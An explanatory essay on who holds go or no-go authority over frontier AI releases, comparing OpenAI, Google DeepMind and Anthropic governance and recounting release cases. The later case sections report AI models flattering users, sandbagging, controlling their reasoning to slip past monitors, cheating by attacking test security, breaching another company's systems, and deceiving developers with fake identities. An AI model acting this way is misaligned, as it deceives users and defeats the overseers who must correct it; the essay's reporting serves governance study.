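# A single accountable officer versus a safety committee in frontier AI risk decisions

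## What is a go or no-go decision, and who can be said to hold it?

In frontier AI, a go or no-go decision is a decision to proceed with, delay or refuse a model's training run, internal use or release. The phrase is familiar from spaceflight, where the flight director asks each station before a launch, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. At an AI company, the people who decide must judge how much harm a new model could do, how well the company's safeguards would prevent it, and whether the remaining danger is acceptable.

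A company can give a go or no-go decision to an accountable officer, one named person who makes the decision and must answer for it afterwards. Or it can use a safety committee, a standing group that reviews the evidence on a model and either recommends or decides. Companies tend to mix the two, which makes it easy to misread who makes the final decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for instance, only makes recommendations, and the chief executive decides.

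### From test results to a decision

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Legislators need a more precise definition, and California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, including later fine-tuning. The bill's text appears in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

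A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results. SB 53 requires frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish one and comply with it. The law addresses catastrophes, meaning single incidents in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A model could do this, for example, by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or by evading its developer's control.

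Most frameworks use thresholds. The company picks a capability that would worry it, such as the ability to help an untrained person make a pathogen, and tests for it as the model develops. If the model reaches the threshold, the company has to add matching safeguards, such as a filter on dangerous requests or tighter security against theft of the model. Staff then test the safeguards and estimate the residual risk, which is the danger that remains with the safeguards in place. If that risk is low enough, the decision is go. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again, or it stops.

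The European Union has written this loop into its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, allows a company that has signed to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if the company has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise the company must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment. It must also leave a safety margin, because the model may improve after testing, testers may have missed some of its capabilities, and users may get around the safeguards.

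It matters who makes the decision because companies' safety frameworks don't determine it mechanically. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. The scores cover only what companies had written down, so actual practice may be better or worse. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that developers often leave out the safety margin, and that nobody has settled how to combine different risks into one verdict or whether one unacceptable risk should be enough for a no-go decision.

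The evidence is also uncertain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which means testers could miss a dangerous capability before release. Someone therefore has to use judgement, and who does so can change the outcome.

### The decisions at stake

Release to the public gets most of the attention, but a company faces at least four decisions of this type.

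- **Continuing training.** A model can become more dangerous partway through its development, and the company has to decide whether to go on before it knows what the finished model will do.
- **Internal use.** Staff often put a new model to work inside the company well before customers see it. Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about how companies make this decision than about how they decide on releases. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, which leaves internal use out, but the statute separately requires a framework to cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally".
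- **Public release.** There is a good deal of room between yes and no here. A company can restrict access to vetted customers, widen it gradually, or keep the model on its own servers.
- **Emergency halt.** The company may have to restrict or withdraw a model that people already use, probably in a hurry and on incomplete information. If it has let the public download the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can't get them back.

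These decisions depend on one another. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, after others like which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. Someone who can decide only on the release may find that colleagues settled the matter months earlier.

### Four powers

"Who decides?" can be a question about any of four powers, which different people may hold.

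To **recommend** is to advise the decision-maker without the power to enforce the advice. To **decide** is to settle the matter, go or no-go. A **veto** is the power to block a decision without the power to make the opposite one, so a safety officer with a veto over model releases can block a release but can't order one. To **review or reverse** is to examine a decision after someone else has made it and, where the reviewer has the authority, to undo it. A board of directors might have this power over a chief executive, though it is worth much less when the decision is hard to undo.

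Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that only some of these amount to control. They want every AI company to say publicly who inside it can stop a training run or a deployment, and they explicitly don't accept the power to recommend stopping, or to ask for a delay, as an answer. (Three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have some stake in the matter.)

This seems right as a definition, but it understates the influence of advice a little. One of their own examples is Sweden's Lagrådet, a council of senior judges that examines bills before parliament votes. The council can't stop a bill, but its opinion accompanies the bill, so a government that proceeds despite objections has to do so openly. An advisory committee whose objections reach the board or the public has more influence than one whose memo reaches only the chief executive, even though neither has a veto.

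Company documents often leave all this vague. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks, and ten got at least 50% for having a defined go or no-go procedure, the strongest part of their decision-making rules. But the review found it unclear who has the final decision or a veto.

### Authority and accountability

Authority is the right to make a decision. Accountability is the duty to explain it afterwards and to face consequences if the explanation is inadequate. The same person or body usually has both, but they can be separated. Under Sweden's constitution of 1809, another example in *Who Can Say No?*, the king had the authority to decide, but his decisions were void unless a minister also signed them. The minister therefore had a veto, as well as all of the accountability.

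Rosenbacke and colleagues also divide accountability into having to explain a decision and facing possible consequences for a bad explanation. A name on a record shows who has to explain the decision, but they write that "the name is decoration" if no consequences can follow.

Neither California nor the EU has told companies which person or group must hold the decision. SB 53 puts its duties on the developer as a company. The European Code has companies assign four responsibilities internally: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving independent assurance that it is adequate. A company can meet the Code by giving oversight to a board committee and monitoring to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development. The four responsibilities don't include the power to say "go". A company must tell the EU's AI Office how it decided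 to proceed, but it can organise that decision more or less as it likes.

### What "committee" can mean

A committee can decide in at least three ways. It may vote, and the voting rule then determines who can block a decision. With five members, a simple majority lets three overrule the other two, while a requirement of four votes lets any two block. The committee may instead seek consensus, discussing the decision until nobody objects. Any member can then formally hold it up, though it takes some nerve to be the last one objecting. Or the chair may listen to everyone and then decide alone, which makes the chair a sole decision-maker with advisers, even if the organisation chart shows a committee.

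### Misses and false alarms

Whoever decides can err by approving a model that is too dangerous (a miss) or by blocking one that is safe enough (a false alarm). A miss could lead to deaths, while a false alarm means losing revenue and whatever good the model would have done.

Let *p* be the probability that the model is too dangerous, *M* the loss from a miss and *F* the loss from a false alarm. Releasing the model has an expected loss of *p* × *M*, and blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Blocking therefore has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). Someone who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm should block at any probability above 1%. If a miss is only 19 times as bad, the cut-off rises to 5%. So two people can read the same test results, agree on the probability, and still disagree about the release.

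### An invented example

Suppose a company has finished a model and wants to sell access to it. Its testers gave volunteers with no laboratory training a harmless planning task that stands in for part of the work of making a biological weapon. Those using the model averaged 46 points out of 100, and those using only a web search averaged 38. The margin of error on the difference is 10 points, so the model may help a good deal or not at all. The company's filter catches 98% of dangerous requests in testing, but outside testers found a way around it within two weeks. Engineers have since fixed that flaw. Under its framework, the company can't release the model if it would give novices "meaningful help" that the safeguards don't contain.

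The numbers are made up, but companies have faced this predicament. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

In this simplified example, five senior people look at the results and all put the probability that the model is too dangerous at 3%. The heads of testing and biosecurity think a miss would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so they want to block the release. The heads of product and security and the general counsel think it would be 19 times as bad, so they want to go ahead.

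**A sole officer.** The company has given the decision to its chief risk officer, who hears all five and then decides. The decision now depends on how this one person weighs a miss against a false alarm. If the officer weighs them at 19 to 1, the model is released, and the heads of testing and biosecurity can only argue. Only the officer can stop the release, unless the board has kept the power to reverse it. If someone later uses the model to make a weapon, it is clear that the officer made the decision and must answer for it.

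**A voting committee.** The five vote 3 to 2 for release, and a simple majority is enough to release the model. No single objector can stop it, but the same votes would have blocked the release if the rules had required four in favor. The committee as a body answers for the release, and whether any individual does depends on whether the minutes record how each member voted. Each member of the majority could have stopped the release by switching sides, whereas in a 4 to 1 vote none of them could have done so alone, and each could truthfully say so afterwards.

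**An advisory committee with an executive decider.** The five now only recommend, and the chief executive decides. Suppose the general counsel changes sides and the committee recommends no-go, 3 to 2. The chief executive can still release the model. This is an override, a decision taken against an advisory body's recommendation. The chief executive is accountable for the release, while the committee is accountable only for whether its advice was honest and complete. The committee can neither block nor clear a model, so it would be wrong to say that it "blocked" or "cleared" one.

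Under **dual approval**, two named people, the chief executive and a safety officer, must both agree before a release takes effect. Each therefore holds a veto, so if the chief executive says go and the safety officer says no, the model is not released. If both approve a release and harm follows, both are accountable for it. If the safety officer refuses to release a model that was safe enough, the safety officer alone is accountable for the false alarm.

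A chief executive who can replace the safety officer can also get around the officer's veto, because a new officer can provide the second signature, though the replacement would bring some delay and embarrassment. Rosenbacke and colleagues see the same weakness in plans for outside supervisors, and propose that whoever holds the power to stop should not report to the chief executive.

Dual approval also works differently once the model is on the market. Suppose the chief executive and the safety officer both sign, and a month later the safety officer sees signs of misuse and wants the model withdrawn. If withdrawal also takes two signatures, the safety officer needs the chief executive's consent to withdraw the model, even though the safety officer alone could have blocked its release.

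## Who decides at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic?

At OpenAI, the chief executive makes the go or no-go decision, normally after hearing from a committee. Anthropic requires its chief executive and a designated safety officer to make the decision together. At Google DeepMind, internal review bodies decide, and Google has published little about how they do so.

### OpenAI's advisory group and its chief executive

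Appendix B of OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), divides the work between three parties. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence on a model and makes recommendations. "OpenAI Leadership" is one person, either the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes all the final decisions, including whether to accept the residual risk and whether to deploy the model. Above them is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the board, which can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision.

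Before a release, OpenAI staff test the model for dangerous capabilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which determines whether the model has reached one of two thresholds. A "High" capability makes an existing way of causing severe harm significantly more dangerous, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems. A "Critical" capability creates a new way of causing severe harm, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

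If the model has reached a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. SAG can then ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or recommend deployment, stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

OpenAI's process covers public releases and also significant AI agents that staff use only inside the company, if those agents are a substantial advance on earlier systems. A model with a Critical capability needs adequate safeguards during development as well, and OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

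*Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's short public summary, says that OpenAI Leadership makes the final decision after receiving SAG's guidance. SAG is easily mistaken for the decider because the framework refers to "SAG's decision" and the summary includes "approving deployment" among the group's possible recommendations.

SAG does decide a few matters itself. It makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. It also approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm and are the basis for the thresholds. And it can request a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outsiders. The power over coverage matters most here, because a model outside the framework doesn't have to go through the two reports.

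The SAG chair makes any final decisions the group needs. Appendix B has no voting rule and doesn't require the chair to pass on a minority view. The chair could therefore recommend a release to the chief executive even if most members opposed it, without breaking any rule in the appendix.

### How far the rules bind the chief executive

The chief executive, or the chief executive's delegate, appoints SAG's members and its chair. Members serve for one year and can be reappointed, and OpenAI expects the chair to rotate. OpenAI says this is meant to combine continuity with fresh perspectives, which is a sensible aim. But it also means that members who give the chief executive unwelcome advice depend on the chief executive or the delegate for reappointment.

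OpenAI Leadership can also decide without SAG. The appendix explains this as denying SAG the ability to "filibuster", or block a decision by never finishing its review. A rule like this is probably necessary in an emergency, but the wording isn't limited to emergencies or to cases where SAG has been slow. Going ahead without SAG also leaves less of a record than overriding it. After an override, the files show that SAG recommended against release and Leadership approved it anyway, so a board member can ask why. If SAG never took part, there is no recommendation to compare with the decision.

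The framework does contain a substantive limit. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with a High capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and SAG assesses whether they do. But nothing in Appendix B makes SAG's finding binding. If SAG finds the safeguards inadequate and the chief executive disagrees, the chief executive can conclude that they are good enough and release the model. The chief executive can't openly release a model while saying its safeguards are inadequate, but in a dispute the chief executive also judges whether the company has met the commitment.

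Changes to the framework follow the same route. SAG reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI Leadership decides.

OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that SAG receives, along with SAG's decision and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and SAG's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. This is a useful check because it gives staff a way to find out about an override. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results and its reasoning for the decision, but not what SAG recommended or who decided. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for instance, says "we believe" the safeguards on its Astra model were sufficient for release, but mentions neither SAG nor a decision-maker.

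### The board committee

The SSC began as a committee that advised OpenAI's board. In September 2024, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee. Its chair was Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. Together with the full board, the committee would have the authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

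The attorneys general of Delaware and California strengthened this arrangement in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. They had to be satisfied with the new structure, and they obtained safety commitments. The SSC remains part of the nonprofit. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Its chair can't sit on the business's board but may observe its meetings.

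OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can now veto releases. Appendix B, written six months earlier, understates the committee's power, because it allows the committee only to review decisions and obtain information, and leaves reversals to the board.

The SSC's veto is useful only if the committee learns of a decision in time. Appendix B gives it "visibility into processes" but doesn't require a waiting period before a launch or the committee's consent. Much of what the SSC learns also comes from the executives whose decisions it oversees. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would have regular contact with the safety and security teams. That should help, but how much depends on whether those teams feel free to tell the committee that their chief executive is wrong.

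### OpenAI's second framework and the unfinished rewrite

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with California's SB 53 and the European Code of Practice. It supplements the older framework, which OpenAI (2026) described in its announcement as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document refers readers back to Appendix B for details of who governs deployment.

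OpenAI must now record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would stop holding. This is more demanding than the 2025 text because a later reviewer can check whether any of those conditions has occurred. SAG's recommendations inform the justification "as available and appropriate", so SAG's agreement remains optional.

The document also sets a much lower threshold for harm, close to the one in SB 53. It covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which the Preparedness Framework leaves out. But it is vaguer about who decides. OpenAI writes that a model whose residual risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but does not name who approves it.

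OpenAI Ireland Limited is the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU, and its own board oversees their risks there. The framework doesn't specify whether that board can stop a European release that OpenAI's chief executive has approved.

Control over the rules has also shifted slightly. In 2024 OpenAI planned an integrated safety framework that the SSC would approve. Under the 2026 document, the legal department oversees revisions, and the company presents material changes to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight", which is weaker than approval. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its published framework, but this probably wouldn't stop a chief executive from deciding without SAG, because Appendix B allows it.

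OpenAI is now rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds in the document, which mostly dates from 2023. An unreleased OpenAI model had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment. The statement concerns monitoring, alignment and security, and does not address who makes the final decision. It does describe one direct power that staff have to stop work. The safety, security and research teams are expected to pause an activity if a serious alert comes in and they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

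OpenAI appears not to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines that would require the company to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said a framework to codify them was still in progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes safeguards from research to deployment. If OpenAI adopts the September guidelines, a formal decision will come much earlier in a model's life than under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, and it will matter who judges the documentation.

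The delay is awkward because OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical capability. Astra reached that level before the update, so OpenAI designated it Critical under the old text on 1 September 2026.

SAG oversees the framework with the head of OpenAI's safety organisation. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that this person was leaving and that the replacement would run both research and safety. A single executive might find it easier to get safety work into research projects early, but would also have research deadlines to meet, and OpenAI would have to give the monitoring role under the European Code to someone else.

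It is less clear what happened to the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind is part of Google, so its own leaders don't necessarily have the last word on a Google product. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version, a model that reaches one needs a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The "appropriate governance function" must find the safety case adequate before an external release and some large-scale internal uses.

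That phrase could refer to several bodies. The February 2025 version gave examples, including DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council and its AGI Safety Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks.) The Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed research and projects against Google's AI principles. In 2025 its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led the company's responsibility work. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, led the AGI Safety Council, which dealt with extreme risks from future systems. Google also has a Launch Review forum, which approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council.

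On paper, Google's arrangement is the closest of the three to a decision by committee, since approval comes from a forum rather than a named executive. But Google hasn't published the forum's voting rules, so outsiders can't tell whether its members decide collectively. If a senior executive decides after hearing the others, the arrangement is more like OpenAI's than it appears.

### Anthropic's two signatures

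Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) jointly make the final determination on risk, and each holds a veto.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is a member of staff who is responsible for the whole Responsible Scaling Policy and works alongside the chief executive, unlike the members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Under versions of the policy from 2024 and 2025, the RSO approved training and deployment decisions, settled how to interpret the policy, and received reports that the company had broken it. Reports about the RSO's own conduct could go to the board. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's co-founders, took over the post in October 2024.

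Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a decision when the case for it rests largely on risks that rivals already pose. Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust's main power is to elect directors, eventually a majority of them.

An invented example shows why that case gets special treatment. Suppose rivals' models already create a 2% chance of some catastrophe this year, and releasing one more model would raise it to 2.1%. A company might reasonably say that its model adds only a tenth of a percentage point, so refusing to release it would achieve little. But every company can say this at once, each pointing to what the others have released, and the total risk keeps climbing. A company under commercial pressure will also want to believe this argument.

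OpenAI allows a similar argument but controls it differently. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can relax its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the release and find that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. These conditions are substantial, but OpenAI Leadership decides whether the company has met them, as it decides everything else in the framework. Anthropic's rule takes the decision away from the two people who would normally make it alone.

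### Microsoft, G42 and the study of twelve frameworks

Other developers have made different choices. Under Microsoft's framework of February 2025, the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, receive a recommendation on whether to deploy a model and make the final decision. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, instead gives oversight to a standing group, the Frontier AI Governance Board, which includes its general counsel and its heads of responsible AI and technology risk. Both companies were among the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed in December 2025. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%, so neither company had a strong framework. The scores are also becoming outdated, because Anthropic has since replaced its policy with version 3 and OpenAI has added its second framework.

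### The three arrangements compared

The table lists the published rules. For OpenAI, it combines Appendix B, the 2026 framework and the 2025 commitments to the attorneys general.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who recommends** | SAG, whose chair settles the group's view | Staff submit a safety case | Staff submit risk assessments |
| **Who decides** | The chief executive or a delegate, with or without SAG | Internal governance bodies; the Launch Review forum approves releases | The chief executive and the RSO together |
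| **Who can block** | The SSC can halt a release; SAG can't | The body that reviews the safety case | The chief executive or the RSO; also the board or the Trust if the case rests largely on rivals' risks |
| **Who can reverse** | The board | No published rule for individual decisions | The board, through its general authority over the company |
| **Who appoints them** | The chief executive or a delegate appoints SAG; the SSC belongs to the nonprofit's board | No published appointment rules for the forum | The board appoints the chief executive; the Trust elects directors |
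| **What goes on record** | Reports to SAG, SAG's decision and reasoning, and a written justification for accepting the risk | The safety case; no published voting record | Risk assessments |

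## What happened when these arrangements were tested?

Outsiders know the details of only a few release decisions at these companies. In the earliest case, Microsoft went ahead with a release without asking the committee that was supposed to approve it. In later cases, OpenAI and Anthropic published much of their evidence but said little about who argued for what or who made the final decision.

### The Deployment Safety Board

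Before OpenAI created SAG, it shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft. Either company needed this board's approval to deploy OpenAI's most powerful models. On paper, the board made the decision, whereas SAG only recommends.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on some users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI, told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that the test had used an unreleased version of GPT-4 without the safety board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but after the article appeared it confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. It isn't public who at Microsoft authorised the test, or whether that person knew it needed approval.

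According to *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 book about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the company's directors learned of this by chance, when an employee stopped one of them in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, but that Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

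The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper model that OpenAI announced in November 2023, is about whether the model had to go to the safety board. In Hagey's account, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said it didn't have to. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, who said he had given no such advice. Murati later repeated this account under oath in *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a business, and said Altman's statement was untrue. The *New Yorker* reported in 2026 that Kwon had written at the time that he was confused about where Altman got that impression. Kwon's reply supports Murati's account of what he said, but it doesn't show whether Altman lied or honestly misunderstood.

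The accounts are also less independent than they seem. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, wrote a long memo for the other directors about Altman's conduct. In a 2025 deposition for the lawsuit, Sutskever said that much of the material had come from Murati and that he had relied on second-hand knowledge. The memo therefore provides only weak independent confirmation of what Murati reported. OpenAI points to a law firm's review of Altman's brief removal in November 2023, which concluded that concerns about product safety had not driven the directors' decision. That finding about the directors' motives doesn't settle what Altman told Murati.

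In both cases the committee's power depended on someone else bringing the decision to it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) now decides whether the safety framework covers a model, so an executive can no longer settle that question by citing a lawyer. The chief executive can still decide without SAG.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, praised bad ideas, and encouraged users' anger and doubts. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later.

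OpenAI's post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explained what had gone wrong. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery, so it had only their impressions to weigh against the good results. It launched the update and later described this as the wrong call.

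The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that the doubts came from Model Behavior, a team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, whose members had set up an internal channel to discuss the flattery before the launch. It also reported that people in the trial were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily if they had the new version. The users' apparent approval was therefore partly a commercial result, which the company could easily mistake for evidence of quality.

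In its account, OpenAI does not identify who decided to launch. It is also unclear whether the testers formally recommended against release, so it would be too strong to call the launch an override. But the testers had no veto, and OpenAI launched despite their doubts.

OpenAI's main safety bodies probably had little to do with the update. The Safety Advisory Group's framework covers only severe harms, which excludes flattery. In February, ahead of an AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) told governments that the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees "major model releases". An update to an existing model may not have counted as major, even though it reached a great many people. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems like this even when the evidence is only qualitative and the trial results look good.

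### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic faced similar uncertainty a month later and took the more cautious course, though caution required less sacrifice in this case. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards from level 3 of its AI Safety Level (ASL) scale, which sets stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. It was the first time Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which included filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights.

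The evidence did not show that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. In one trial, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. Anthropic had ruled out a dangerous level of help from earlier models but decided that it could not do so for this one. It described the safeguards as precautionary and provisional.

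Anthropic's policy at the time required both the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the RSO, Jared Kaplan, to approve such decisions. Kaplan answered for the decision in public, at least in the sense of giving reasons. He told *TIME* that the company wasn't claiming to know that the model was dangerous, only that it was close enough that they couldn't rule it out. But Anthropic published a joint conclusion, and outsiders can't tell whether Kaplan and Amodei agreed from the start or one persuaded the other.

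Anthropic's release decision was a weak test of dual approval, because the company could release the model and add the safeguards on the same day. An executive eager to sell the model and an executive worried about biological weapons could both accept that. A harder test would be deciding whether to release a model whose safeguards weren't ready when a rival was about to launch.

### Claude Mythos Preview

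In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to large technology companies and several dozen other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, mentions Anthropic's decision as a precedent for OpenAI's later refusal.

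Anthropic released one model only to selected customers, not to the public. According to the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies it, the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. The policy left the decision to Anthropic's discretion, and Anthropic restricted the release because of the model's skill at cyberattacks.

That makes the case less informative about the RSO than it first appears. The RSO's published powers concern decisions under the policy, and a company can decide not to sell a product without anyone vetoing the sale. Limiting access could have been the chief executive's decision, a joint decision by the two officers, or one agreed by the wider leadership. Anthropic presented the choice as the company's and did not describe the RSO's part in it.

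### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published far more about GPT-6 Astra than about any of its earlier release decisions. The first public sign of a problem was OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August. The night before, the company had concluded from experts' assessments and its own tests that it could not rule out a Critical capability, the highest level in its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

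By 1 September the company was sure. Experts had set Astra to work on a hardened web browser, and it built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. The victim only had to open a file. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. In another test, built from 20 recently disclosed flaws, it found and used two others that nobody had known about.

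OpenAI nevertheless judged that the safeguards made the risk low enough for release. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, OpenAI also relied on automated filters and kept the most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers. In other tests, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried it.

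The precautions delayed parts of the model's development and release by several weeks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

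One part of the evidence pointed the other way. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer, and Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling that reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the models had to follow odd instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about a thousand tokens (short pieces of text), Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time and its predecessor 16.1%. Astra could also underperform on purpose without being detected when OpenAI told it to, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

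OpenAI disclosed all this on the day of release in its *Safety overview* (2026). It defended the release on the grounds that the evasion had happened mostly when testers asked for it, and that Astra broke security rules less often overall than its predecessor. It also said it would not let monitoring get worse beyond a certain limit unless it had new ways of showing that a model was aligned, but it put no number on the limit. The argument is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the alignment tests, which have weaknesses. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how the cheating test related to Astra's training and to warn that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. If training covered situations similar to those in the test, a perfect score is weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in unfamiliar ones.

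The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 28 September that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that, in some of these attacks, the model created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, so the result may overstate what it would do in real use. The result shows that competent people could read the model's behaviour differently from OpenAI, though not that the release was a mistake.

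### Did the board committee clear Astra?

OpenAI's announcements of 1 and 3 September leave out what SAG recommended and who accepted the residual risk. There is no public evidence that anyone overruled or bypassed SAG, but the announcements would read the same if someone had.

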